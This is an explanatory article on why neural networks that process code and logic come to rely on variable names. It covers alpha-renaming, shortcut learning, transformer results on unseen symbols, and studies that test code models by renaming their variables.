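# Why neural networks that rely on variable names generalise poorly, and how invariance to renaming helps

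## Variables, renaming and invariance

A variable is a name that stands for something else, such as a number in an equation, a value in a program or a statement in a logical formula. The writer chooses the name, and another would usually work just as well. Neural networks that process code and formulae receive names as symbols like any others, with nothing to mark them as interchangeable. In training, they often learn to use particular names as evidence of what the text means, so they can become less accurate when the names change. Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy, and some have built networks for which consistently renaming the variables in the input provably changes nothing in the answer except those names.

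Here is one short Python function under three sets of names:

```python
def f(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total

def f(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1

def f(total):
    prices = 0
    for filename in total:
        prices = prices + filename
    return prices
```

Given the list [2, 3, 4], all three versions return 9. The running sum starts at 0 and becomes 2, then 5, then 9, whether its name is `total`, `var1` or `prices`. Python uses a name only to find the value it stored under that name, so the result depends on which places share a name, not on how the name is spelled. The running sum appears in the same four places in each version. A person will find the third version unpleasant to read because its names suggest the wrong things.

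### Bound names, free names and capture

Not every name can be treated this way. Logicians distinguish the names that can from those that can't using the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that Alonzo Church defined in the 1930s. In it, λx.x+1 is the function that takes x and returns x+1. The λx is a *binder*, and the expression after the dot is its *scope*. An occurrence of x inside that scope is *bound*, and an occurrence that no binder covers is *free*.

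The same name can be both free and bound in one expression. Selinger's *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* (2008) give the example (λx.xy)(λy.yz), where xy means "apply x to y". Here x is bound and z is free, while y is free in the first half and bound in the second. The notes also point out that binding is common in mathematics and programming. For example, x is bound in ∫₀¹ x² dx, in a sum that runs from x = 1 to 10, and in the C function `int succ(int x) { return x+1; }`. Replacing x with t throughout any of these doesn't change the meaning, but renaming a free name can, because its meaning comes from outside the expression.

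Trouble starts when a bound name and a free name collide:

```python
rate = 5
def add_rate(x):
    return x + rate
```

Calling `add_rate(2)` gives 7. Suppose a programmer renames `x` to `rate`. The last line becomes `return rate + rate`, both occurrences now refer to the parameter, and `add_rate(2)` gives 4. The binder has *captured* a name that used to refer to a variable outside the function. Renaming `x` to `t` would have been harmless. The *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* allow replacing the x of λx.M by y only if y does not already occur in M. Two terms are *alpha-equivalent* if a series of such renamings, applied anywhere inside them, turns one into the other.

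Capture can also happen when one substitutes an expression for a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) uses the function λx.λy.x(y−5), which takes x, then y, and multiplies x by y−5. Suppose the function is applied to 2y, where this y is a free name from outside. Plain substitution yields λy.2y(y−5), in which λy wrongly binds the outside y. Renaming the bound y to z first gives the correct result, λz.2y(z−5). If the outside y is 3 and the next argument is 10, the correct function returns 6 × 5 = 30, while the one from plain substitution returns 20 × 5 = 100.

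Experts have made this kind of mistake. Cheney (2005), in *Nominal Logic and Abstract Syntax*, lists the logicians Hilbert and Ackermann among those who made errors in handling bound variables, and mentions a well-known scoping bug in the programming language LISP. Cheney also traces a simple safeguard to Frege's *Begriffsschrift*, the first systematic treatment of predicate logic. Wherever letters differed before a renaming, they must still differ after it. Changing `x + rate` to `rate + rate` breaks this rule.

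A renaming that keeps different names different is one-to-one, and the simplest one swaps two names everywhere. Pitts (2003), in *Nominal logic, a first order theory of names and binding*, shows that swapping preserves alpha-equivalence, while replacing one name with another may not. For example, λb.a and λc.a are alpha-equivalent because they differ only in the name of the bound variable, and both return a for any argument. Replacing the free a with b turns the first into λb.b, which returns its argument, and the second into λc.b, which always returns b, so they are no longer equivalent. Swapping a and b instead gives λa.b and λc.b, which are still equivalent. Cheney describes one-to-one renamings as "inherently capture-avoiding".

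### Atomic propositions and temporal logic

Many of the experiments on renaming use logic instead of code, partly because existing software can check every answer. In propositional logic the variables are *atomic propositions* (a, b, c and so on), each either true or false. Connectives such as ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) join them into formulae. A formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of truth values makes it true. For example, a ∧ ¬b is satisfiable because it is true when a is true and b is false, but a ∧ ¬a is unsatisfiable because it is false whether a is true or false.

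Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, adds time to propositional logic. Engineers use it to specify how systems should behave. Xb means that b holds at the next step. The formula a U c, read "a until c", means that c holds at some step and a holds at every step before it. A solution is a *trace*, a sequence that specifies what holds at each step, rather than a single set of truth values.

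A tiny example is a ∧ Xb: a holds now, and b holds at the next step. One trace that satisfies it is

a ; b ; {1}

The semicolons separate the steps, and the part in braces repeats forever. The 1 means "true", so anything may happen from the third step on. The trace is a solution whether a stands for "a request arrives" and b for "the server replies", or they stand for something about traffic lights.

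### Alpha-renaming as a map on symbols

In the lambda calculus sense, a and b in this formula are free because no binder covers them, so the rule for renaming bound variables doesn't apply to them. But if we rename them in the same way in both the formula and the trace, a correct pair stays correct. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2025) bases its definition on this observation, and that definition is the one that matters most for neural networks.

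Let V be the vocabulary, the set of all symbols (*tokens*) that may appear in the text. Split it into two parts, V = I ∪ N. The set I holds the *interchangeable tokens*, which a reader must be able to tell apart but which have no meaning of their own. The set N holds everything with a fixed meaning, such as operators, constants and punctuation. An *alpha-renaming* is a function f from V to V such that

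- f is a bijection, so every token goes to exactly one token and no two go to the same one;
- f(t) = t for every token t in N.

The function f permutes the interchangeable tokens, leaves the rest unchanged, and acts token by token on both the input and the output. A choice of I, the set of interchangeable tokens, is valid only if every possible f turns a valid input-output pair into another valid pair with the same meaning.

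Işık and colleagues write formulae with the operator first, so a ∧ Xb becomes `&aXb`. The pair (`&aXb`, `a; b; {1}`) is alpha-equivalent to (`&bXa`, `b; a; {1}`) and, if c and d are also in the vocabulary, to (`&cXd`, `c; d; {1}`). A problem that uses k of n available names has n!/(n−k)! such variants, which is 60 for three names out of five and 30,240 for five out of ten. Alpha-covariance is a score for how far a model's answers agree across the variants.

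Which names belong in I depends on the field. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) use the same definition and list atomic propositions in logic, bound variables in programming languages, and universally quantified variables (the x in "for every x") in theorem proving. They call the choice straightforward, which is true for their logical formulae, but code needs more care. If f swaps `x` and `rate` inside `add_rate`, no variable is captured, but the function now reads an outside variable called `x`, so the line `rate = 5` has to change too. Either f must cover the whole program or `rate` belongs in N. The name of a built-in function such as `print` always belongs in N.

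Even a parameter's name can be visible outside its function. Python code can call the first function above as `f(prices=[2, 3, 4])`, and that call fails if the parameter has been renamed `var0`. Renaming an ordinary parameter safely therefore requires updating any calls that pass it by name. The Python proposal for "positional-only" parameters introduced a way to define parameters that callers cannot refer to by name.

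### Invariance and equivariance

M(x) denotes the output of a model M on input x. M can respect renaming in two ways, and which one is right depends on the question.

Suppose the question is "does this formula have a solution?" For a ∧ ¬b the answer is yes. Rename a to c and b to d, and the answer for c ∧ ¬d is still yes. The output should not change at all:

M(f(x)) = M(x)

A model with this property for every alpha-renaming f is *renaming-invariant*.

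Now suppose the request is "give a solution". For a ∧ ¬b a correct output is `a1b0`, meaning a = 1 (true) and b = 0 (false). For c ∧ ¬d the output `a1b0` would be useless, since it does not mention c or d. The names in the output have to change exactly as they did in the input:

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

A model with this property is *renaming-equivariant*. Both cases also occur in code, where a model should be invariant when detecting bugs and equivariant when writing the next line.

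The first equation is a special case of the second. If the output is only "yes" or "no", it consists of fixed tokens that f does not change, so f(M(x)) = M(x). This may be why authors use "invariant" and "equivariant" loosely. Işık and Li call their main theorem "Alpha-Renaming Invariance", although it states the second equation. Pitts, conversely, calls a logical property "equivariant" when a swap does not change its truth.

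Both equations are independent of whether a model's answers are correct. A model that sets every proposition to false is equivariant, but it fails on the formula a. A model can also answer correctly without being equivariant. For example, it might solve a ∨ b with a = 1 and c ∨ d with d = 1. Both answers are correct, but renaming a to c and b to d turns the first answer into c = 1, so the model's choice depended on something other than the structure of the formula.

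A deterministic model M that is exactly equivariant also cannot introduce a new name into its output when at least two names are unused, because nothing in the input distinguishes one unused name from another. Suppose the input x contains neither c nor d, and let f swap those two names. Then f(x) = x, so M(x) = M(f(x)) = f(M(x)). Swapping c and d therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the output can contain neither name. This does no harm when solving formulae, since a solution needs only the names in the formula.

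### The embedding table

The design of a standard neural network guarantees neither equation, because of how it turns text into numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. In the logic experiments each proposition and each operator is one token, while models for general text often split a long identifier into several. The network then looks up each token in an *embedding table*, which has one row per token. The row is a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in the LTL models of Işık and colleagues), called the token's *embedding*. From then on the network computes only with vectors. At the output, it scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next, often using the same table.

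The numbers in the table usually start out random, and training adjusts them. Nothing in this procedure ties the row for a to the row for b, so the network has to learn from examples that the two play the same role. Işık and colleagues note that an ordinary model must learn what a proposition is from scratch for every proposition token. Until the network has learned this, a formula and its renamed version are different inputs to it, and M(f(x)) = f(M(x)) holds only to the extent that training makes it hold.

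Giving all interchangeable tokens the same embedding would make the network invariant to renaming, but it would also make a ∧ ¬a and a ∧ ¬b look identical, and only the second has a solution. Işık and Li describe the central tension as the need for embeddings to carry identity so that the network can tell symbols apart, when any reliance on that identity undermines invariance.

The problem is even worse for names from outside the training data. A proposition that was not in the vocabulary has no row, so the network can neither read nor produce it. Adding a row afterwards does not help by itself, because the numbers in it are untrained. With familiar names, the network can instead learn too much from the name. If `total` nearly always holds a sum in the training code, its row can come to encode that association, and the network can use it as a *shortcut*, a rule that works on data like the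 training data but fails when conditions change.

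## How a network comes to rely on names

Training adjusts a network towards any rule that gives right answers on the training data, whether or not it is the rule people had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where networks learned a different rule. Some networks recognised cows well on grass but not on a beach, because the cows in their training pictures mostly stood on grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

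Geirhos and colleagues classify rules by how far they generalise. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but not on fresh examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both, so testing on a random split of the data doesn't distinguish it from the intended rule. They demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes changed corners. Shape, size and location all gave the right answer in training, and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended cue.

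The rule a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, optimisation method and loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Geirhos and colleagues note that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, networks tend to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because it usually contains the same correlations.

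### A name that is right 95% of the time

Variable names correlate with what code does but don't determine it, much as grass correlates with cows in photographs. Programmers choose names to match what the code does, and a network can pick up on a name easily, since a single token's embedding may be enough. To work out from structure that a variable holds a sum, the network has to find the places where the name occurs, detect that one line sets it to zero and another adds to it inside a loop, and combine these facts.

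Suppose a network must decide whether a variable holds a running sum, and half of the variables do. It has two cues, each pointing to yes or no. In training the name is right 95% of the time, and what the network can compute from structure is right 90% of the time. The cues make their errors independently. The best way to combine them is to add them up, weighting each by its log-odds:

- name: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
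- structure: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the network follows the name whenever the two cues conflict. Structure affects only its confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict. Training accuracy is 95%, the same as the name alone would give.

If the variables are now renamed at random, the name is right only half the time. The network still follows the name in every case, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A network that used structure alone would have scored 90% both before and after the renaming. On an ordinary test set, though, the network that relies on names would have scored higher, 95% to 90%. After the renaming, the cues conflict in half of all cases, and in those the network that relies on names is right only 10% of the time, though its confidence is still 68%.

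These weights are the best possible ones for the training data, so the learning itself did not fail. A good name can also slow the learning of structure. At the start of training, when every prediction is 50%, the gradient (the signal that adjusts a weight) for the structure cue has size 0.40. If the name's weight reaches 2.94 first, that gradient drops to 0.076, because the name already predicts most of the answers. In this tiny model the structure weight would still reach 2.20 eventually, but a deep network must first learn to compute the structure cue, so the weaker gradient may matter more there.

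### Easy to learn or good at predicting

Neural networks can rely on a shortcut more than the statistics of the data justify. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial datasets with two features. The core feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable but was easier to extract, for instance because its values were larger. They counted a trained network as biased only to the extent that it relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier for the same data did.

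When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Using some approximations, Hermann and colleagues also proved that when two features are equally predictive, a very wide two-layer network is always biased towards the more available one if it has ReLU units (a common nonlinear type), but has no such bias if it is linear.

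They also varied availability by placing features behind layers of nonlinear transformation, and the bias grew when the core feature lay deeper than the shortcut. This seems the closest match to names and structure, since a name can be read directly from the input and structure takes several steps to compute. The experiments used vectors and images, so applying them to identifiers is an inference. Predictivity and availability also aren't fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label, so a name may be easier to learn because it predicts well.

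### Swapping the alphabets

Another way to test for name shortcuts is to give each answer its own alphabet in training and swap the alphabets in the test. In *Do Transformers use variable binding?*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2022) did this with BERT and RoBERTa, which use the *transformer* architecture behind most current language models. They reported that both models could still copy and reverse strings perfectly after the swap, but failed completely at classifying them. They later withdrew that version of the paper because of an error in the experiment code.

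A later version used a different model, T5, so it doesn't tell us whether the BERT results would have held. In it, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, divided 20 letters into two sets of ten. For palindrome detection, for example, every palindrome in training used letters from one set and every non-palindrome used letters from the other. In the test it was the other way round. They also ran versions in which 1% or 10% of the training examples broke the pattern, and a "new letters" version that trained on one set for both answers and tested on the other. These are T5's accuracies:

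| Task | New letters | Swapped | Swapped, 1% exceptions | Swapped, 10% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a string | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 97% | 72% | 99% | 99% |
| Recognise a copy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognise a reversal | 88% | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Recognise a palindrome | 100% | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| Recognise a non-palindrome | 90% | 0% | 2% | 91% |
| Recognise a repeated letter | 96% | 8% | 27% | 30% |
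| Recognise no repeated letter | 100% | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the classification tasks. A score near zero means T5 gave the answer that had been paired with those letters in training. The tasks weren't too hard for T5, because it could apply the same rules to new letters when the letters were unrelated to the answer.

With no exceptions in the training data, the letters and the intended rule both fit it perfectly. With 1% exceptions, the letters are right 99% of the time and the rule 100%, yet T5 still judged palindromes by their letters. At 10%, it used the rule for palindromes but still mostly judged repetition by the letters. This looks like the bias that Hermann and colleagues found, in which a model relies on an easy cue over a more accurate one. Repetition is plausibly the hardest rule to compute, since the two matching letters can be anywhere in the string.

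Copying generalised better than classification, though less cleanly than in the withdrawn results. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that copying is easier because the model writes one token at a time and can look up one input position at each step, while a classifier must make all its comparisons in a single pass. They also warn that success on new letters doesn't prove that a model has learned an abstract rule, because similar embeddings might produce the same result.

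### How reliance on names develops in training

Reliance on particular tokens can replace an earlier ability to use structure. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied BERT-type models saved at different stages of training. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings, then tested whether the two could still be told apart from the model's internal vectors. Early in training they could, because their positions in the sentence distinguish them. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to chance. The models also increasingly classified the words in "The happy is dog" by identity instead of position.

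In a small artificial version of the task, 10% of the words could be either nouns or adjectives. Memorising words could therefore give at most 95% accuracy, while using the sentence structure could give 100%. The model's ability to handle random embeddings still peaked early and then faded. When no words were ambiguous, Anand and colleagues found that the model did not develop a solution based on context.

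In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on 17-line programs whose variable names were random letters that carried no information. A program might include `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j` among irrelevant assignments, then ask for the value of `w`. Accuracy started at about 12% and jumped to 56% when the model learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, where the right value often was. Much later, it rose above 99.9% as the model learned to follow the chain of assignments. The new mechanism built on the early rule and overrode it only when needed. So a transformer can learn to track variables from data alone, at least when the names don't help and the remaining shortcuts fail often enough.

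### The theory of unseen symbols

Wu and colleagues used the same 26 letters in training and testing. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?*, ask what happens with symbols that never appeared in training. They define *template tasks*, in which each example comes from a template with wildcards, such as these two:

- `α=1;β=-1;print(α)`, with the answer +1
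- `α=1;β=-1;print(β)`, with the answer −1

Each example is a template with every wildcard replaced by a different symbol. The answer depends only on the template. The test uses the same templates with new symbols, so it tests renaming invariance on unseen names. An even simpler task is to decide whether two symbols are the same, with the templates αα (answer +1) and αβ (answer −1).

In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The input has a separate slot for each symbol at each position, which holds 1 if the symbol is there and 0 otherwise. Suppose C and D never appear in training. Their slots are always 0, so the examples never change the weights attached to them, which keep their random starting values. The strings CC and CD differ only in whether the second position holds C or D. The weights for C and D there come from the same random distribution,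 so the network's average output over many random starts is the same value, m, for both strings. The right answers are +1 for CC and −1 for CD, so the expected squared error is at least (m−1)² on CC and at least (m+1)² on CD. Whatever m is, at least one of these is 1 or more, so on that string the network does no better than it would by always answering 0.

More training data doesn't help. A fully connected network with suitable weights could solve the task, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the standard training methods won't find such weights.

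**Why transformers can succeed.** A transformer's *attention* compares the vectors at different positions, so it has access to which positions hold the same symbol. One can write this as a table with a 1 wherever two positions match:

| String | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CC, position 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CC, position 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CD, position 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CD, position 2 | 0 | 1 |

AA has the same table as CC, and AB has the same as CD. Renaming never changes the table.

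The main theorem concerns a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the last layer is trained. With high probability, its error on any string that matches a template, including one with unseen symbols, is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed chance of an unlucky result, and C is a constant that depends on the task. ρ measures the variety of names. If the most common name in any template appears in one in 50 of that template's examples, ρ is 50. If each example uses two names drawn evenly from a pool of ten, each name appears in one example in five, so ρ is only 5. Adding examples without adding names does not change the second term.

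Variety in the names helps because examples then rarely share names, so an example's similarity to the others depends almost entirely on its template. A string with new names has nearly the same pattern of similarities to the training data as other examples of its template, so the prediction is close to the average answer for that template. In experiments, ordinary transformers with all layers trained also improved on unseen names as the data grew, but they needed a lot of data for such simple tasks.

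### Two extra numbers per attention head

Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore added two trainable numbers, a and b, to each *attention head*, a unit that determines which positions to read from and what to pass on.

An attention head normally uses learned matrices to score each pair of positions, and the scores determine which positions it attends to. The change adds to each score the dot product of the two positions' vectors, multiplied by a number *a*. This dot product tends to be large when both positions hold the same symbol, even one that was not in the training data, so the head doesn't have to learn from examples how to recognise a match. On several template tasks, the change cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

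In some tasks the answer is itself a symbol, as in `α="γ";β="δ";print(α)`, whose answer is γ. A standard transformer can fail even when it only has to repeat a single unseen symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, for very large embeddings, the error on an unseen symbol doesn't start to fall when training begins. Training changes the network along the directions of the embeddings it has seen, and the unseen symbol's embedding is almost perpendicular to all of them. In their experiments, larger embeddings made copying worse. To help with these tasks, a modified attention head multiplies the vector it is reading by a number b and adds the result directly to its output. A larger b makes copying easier for every symbol, so what the network learns from familiar symbols carries over to new ones.

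The two numbers also helped slightly with ordinary text. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles with and without the 288 extra numbers. Adding them lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

### When several names are new

Copying one unseen symbol is easier for a network than keeping several apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained transformers on logic problems with rules such as "if A then B", and kept 100 tokens out of training. Standard models failed when even one symbol was unseen. A model with a separate copying mechanism and 9,600 different symbols in training could handle one unseen symbol, but it still failed when all the symbols were unseen, however varied the training data.

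At least part of the cause lies in the output layer, which has a vector for scoring each token as the possible next one. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training pushes the scores of all unseen tokens down in much the same way. *Weight decay*, a common technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights, also shrinks the differences between their vectors. Lazić and colleagues proved that, with basic gradient descent, each training step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

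1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is a limit on the length of the network's final internal vectors, and p is the highest probability the network still gives to either token. Once p is small enough, the factor is below 1 and the vectors move together. In these models the same vectors also serve as the input embeddings, so the network can barely tell the new names apart when reading them either.

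Keeping all the embeddings at their random starting values solved the problem, and so did resetting them every 100 steps, given enough variety in the symbols or the copying mechanism. But general-purpose language models usually benefit from trained embeddings.

The same collapse appears in Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, which has 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the reserved tokens' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic problems. It needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy when the variable names were reserved tokens, but under 500 when they were letters or English adjectives. Letters gave the most stable results, perhaps because the model had already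 seen them often as variable names.

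## Testing code models by renaming

To find out whether a trained model relies on names, a tester can give it the same program twice, with different names each time, and compare its answers. The tester needs only the answers, so this works even on commercial models whose internal vectors outsiders can't examine.

A renaming test requires a task whose right answer stays the same when the names change. Predicting what a program returns works well because Python can compute the right answer, which doesn't depend on the names. A model that answers 9 for one version of the running-sum function and 12 for another has been affected by something other than what the code does. If the answer contains names, the tester has to undo the renaming before marking it. For example, if `total` became `id_000` in the program, the tester changes `id_000` in the answer back to `total`.

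### Choosing the new names

The result depends a lot on which names the tester puts in. Here are four ways to rename `total`:

| New name | Kind | What changes for the model |
|---|---|---|
| `var1` | Neutral | It loses a helpful clue |
| `qZtRwXbe` | Random string | It loses the clue and gets a name it has probably never seen |
| `amount` | Plausible | It gets a different clue that fits about as well |
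| `filename` | Misleading | It gets a false clue |

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with the original names, 85% with neutral ones and 70% with misleading ones. The 5-point drop with neutral names shows how much the helpful names contributed, and the further 15-point drop with misleading names shows how much the model relies on names even when they contradict the code. A model can do well with neutral names and badly with misleading ones, so a test with only neutral names may miss this reliance.

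Results from tests that use random strings as names are harder to interpret. The model may receive `qZtRwXbe` as several tokens that rarely occur together and struggle to keep track of them, even if it never used the meaning of the original name, `total`. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) avoided this problem in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* by drawing names from 50 large Python projects, choosing common names more often. Such names are familiar to the model but usually unrelated to the program, and some will mislead it by accident.

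The tester also has to decide how many new names to try in each program. Trying one random name estimates how often an ordinary renaming changes the model's answer. Searching through many names for one that changes the answer estimates the worst case, and the same model can score far lower on this test.

A renaming test needs a control, such as rearranging the code while leaving the names alone. If accuracy falls just as much on the rearranged code, the model may be sensitive to any change, not only to renaming. Some models also give different answers when given the same input twice, so a few answers would change even without renaming. Testers can avoid this by making the model always pick its most likely next token.

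### Renaming and scrambling

Unlike renaming, *scrambling* picks a new name for each occurrence of a variable separately. Here is the running-sum function after scrambling its three names:

```python
def f(price):
    total = 0
    for prices in total:
        price = total + prices
    return price
```

This is no longer the same program. It stops with an error, because Python can't loop over the number 0.

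Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, told the two apart by taking every pair of places that refer to the same variable in the original and counting how many pairs still share a name afterwards. The original running-sum function has eight such pairs: six among the four places where the running sum appears, one for the list and one for the price. Consistent renaming keeps all eight. The scrambled version above keeps three, about as many as expected by chance, since two places that draw at random from three names match a third of the time.

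The check showed that the first run had mistakenly renamed everything consistently instead of scrambling the names, as Asjad had planned. This preserved the information that scrambling was supposed to destroy, and all of the pairs survived. After the correction, 28% survived, close to the 32% expected by chance.

The study was about *decompilers*, programs that turn compiled software back into readable code. Compiling usually discards the original variable names, so the decompiler makes up names like `param_1` and `iVar1`. Asjad asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to replace these with descriptive names, then scored how similar their names were to the original programmer's. Asjad included 20 new, unpublished functions to rule out memorised answers.

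On those functions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.309 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.328, while names for the wrong function would have scored 0.237 and 0.223 respectively. Acceptable synonyms that Asjad picked by hand scored 0.435, so the models recovered only some of the original meaning. Neither consistent renaming nor scrambling made a measurable difference to either model. In a function that counts vowels, one of the study's 25 textbook functions, Claude Sonnet 5 named the counter `vowelCount` when it saw the intact code and `vowel_count` when it saw either altered version.

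A model can therefore give steady answers after renaming without following how the variables are used. The two models tested did equally well when scrambling had left almost no variable use to follow. They may have relied on what scrambling leaves intact, such as comparisons, constants and the shape of the loops, or on general naming habits. The test would also have missed effects smaller than about 0.056, which is more than a quarter of the roughly 0.2 range from chance to a good synonym. Both models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

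### Gains can hide losses

Comparing average accuracy before and after a renaming can be misleading, because new successes cancel out new failures. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) reports a clear case. SystemVerilog is a language for designing and checking computer hardware. The models read part of a design and wrote *assertions*, statements that a checking tool can verify, such as "when `a` is false and `b` is true, `x` takes the value of `z`". The 40 programs needed 295 assertions in total.

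After Aditi replaced the names with neutral ones like `id_000`, the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose from 53.9% to 63.7%. From those two figures alone, one would conclude that renaming helped. The individual assertions show more:

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 128 | 31 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 | 76 |

The model gained 60 right answers and lost 31 of the 159 it had before, or 19.5%. In total, 31% of its answers switched between right and wrong. The model always picked its most likely token, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the switches. Aditi suggests that neutral names may remove misleading clues in some programs and useful ones in others, but did not test this.

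The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Its accuracy fell by just one point, which conceals 21 losses and 18 gains.

The 9.8-point gain is uncertain. Assertions from the same program tend to succeed or fail together, so the study has closer to 40 independent cases than 295, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points. It's also doubtful that names were the main problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite lost 27.0% of its right answers when redundant parentheses were added without changing any names. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 21.8% with parentheses and 10.2% with renaming. These two small models seem sensitive to how code looks in general.

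### Alpha-covariance

Comparing one renamed version with the original gives only two answers per problem. Alpha-covariance, which Işık and colleagues introduced for their logic experiments, covers many renamings at once. Let P be a set of inputs that are all renamings of one another. The tester collects the model's answer to each, undoes the renaming in each answer, and puts the results in a set U. Answers that agree count once, so |U| is the number of different answers. Then

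alpha-covariance = 1 − (|U| − 1) / (|P| − 1)

The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if no two do.

Take the formula a ∨ b ("a or b") and suppose the available names are a, b and c. There are six ways to write it. Imagine a model that usually makes the first proposition true and the other false, but does the opposite for c ∨ a:

| Input | Model's answer | After undoing the renaming |
|---|---|---|
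| a ∨ b | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| b ∨ a | b = 1, a = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| a ∨ c | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| c ∨ a | c = 0, a = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| b ∨ c | b = 1, c = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| c ∨ b | c = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |

The last column contains two different answers, so |U| = 2 and |P| = 6, and the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Like equivariance, alpha-covariance doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. All six answers are correct in this example. Conversely, when Işık and colleagues tested the general-purpose language model Llama 3.2 on their LTL problems, it solved only 24% of them but still had an alpha-covariance between 0.62 and 0.68.

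The formula counts different answers but ignores how often each one occurs, so a model that split its six answers three and three would also score 0.8. The score also depends on the number of renamings. Two different answers across 120 renamings give 1 − 1/119, or about 0.99. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so even a model that guesses at random each time would score about 0.99 with 120 renamings. The measure therefore suits tasks with many possible answers, such as writing a trace. For yes-or-no questions, it's more useful to report how often the answer changes.

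### The first tests, from 2019 to 2023

Early renaming tests used small specialised networks such as *code2vec*, which takes the body of a Java method (roughly, a function) and predicts the method's name. In Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, it correctly predicted `sort` for a sorting method with 98.54% confidence. Renaming one variable from `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% confidence.

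Yefet and colleagues used the gradient to find `ttypes`, a name that would be hard to guess. They kept the network's weights fixed, unlike in training, and computed how the name should change. Then they picked the real name that best matched that change, checked the prediction, and repeated the process a few times if necessary.

Researchers renamed one variable in each of a set of methods that code2vec had named correctly. Trying several random names per method changed 66% of the predictions. Names chosen using the model's gradient changed 94% in the same number of tries.

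Networks that process a program as a graph were more robust to renaming. Their task was to fill a blank in a C# program with the right variable, and the researchers renamed an unrelated variable. Using the gradient to choose the new name changed 42% of correct answers in one network and 16% in another, while randomly changing letters in the name changed only about 4% in both. The comparison with code2vec isn't quite fair, though, because the graph networks chose between at most five or so variables, while code2vec chose from about 200,000 method names and so had many more ways to go wrong.

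Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, renamed one variable at a time in Java projects that the models had not trained on. They used neutral names such as `var0` and didn't search for names that would mislead the models. The renaming changed between 42% and 57% of the predictions of code2vec and its successor, code2seq. In one method, replacing `other` with `var0` changed code2vec's prediction from the correct `compareTo` to `getCount`. The share of code2vec's predictions that changed fell from 55% with the smallest training set to 42% with the largest.

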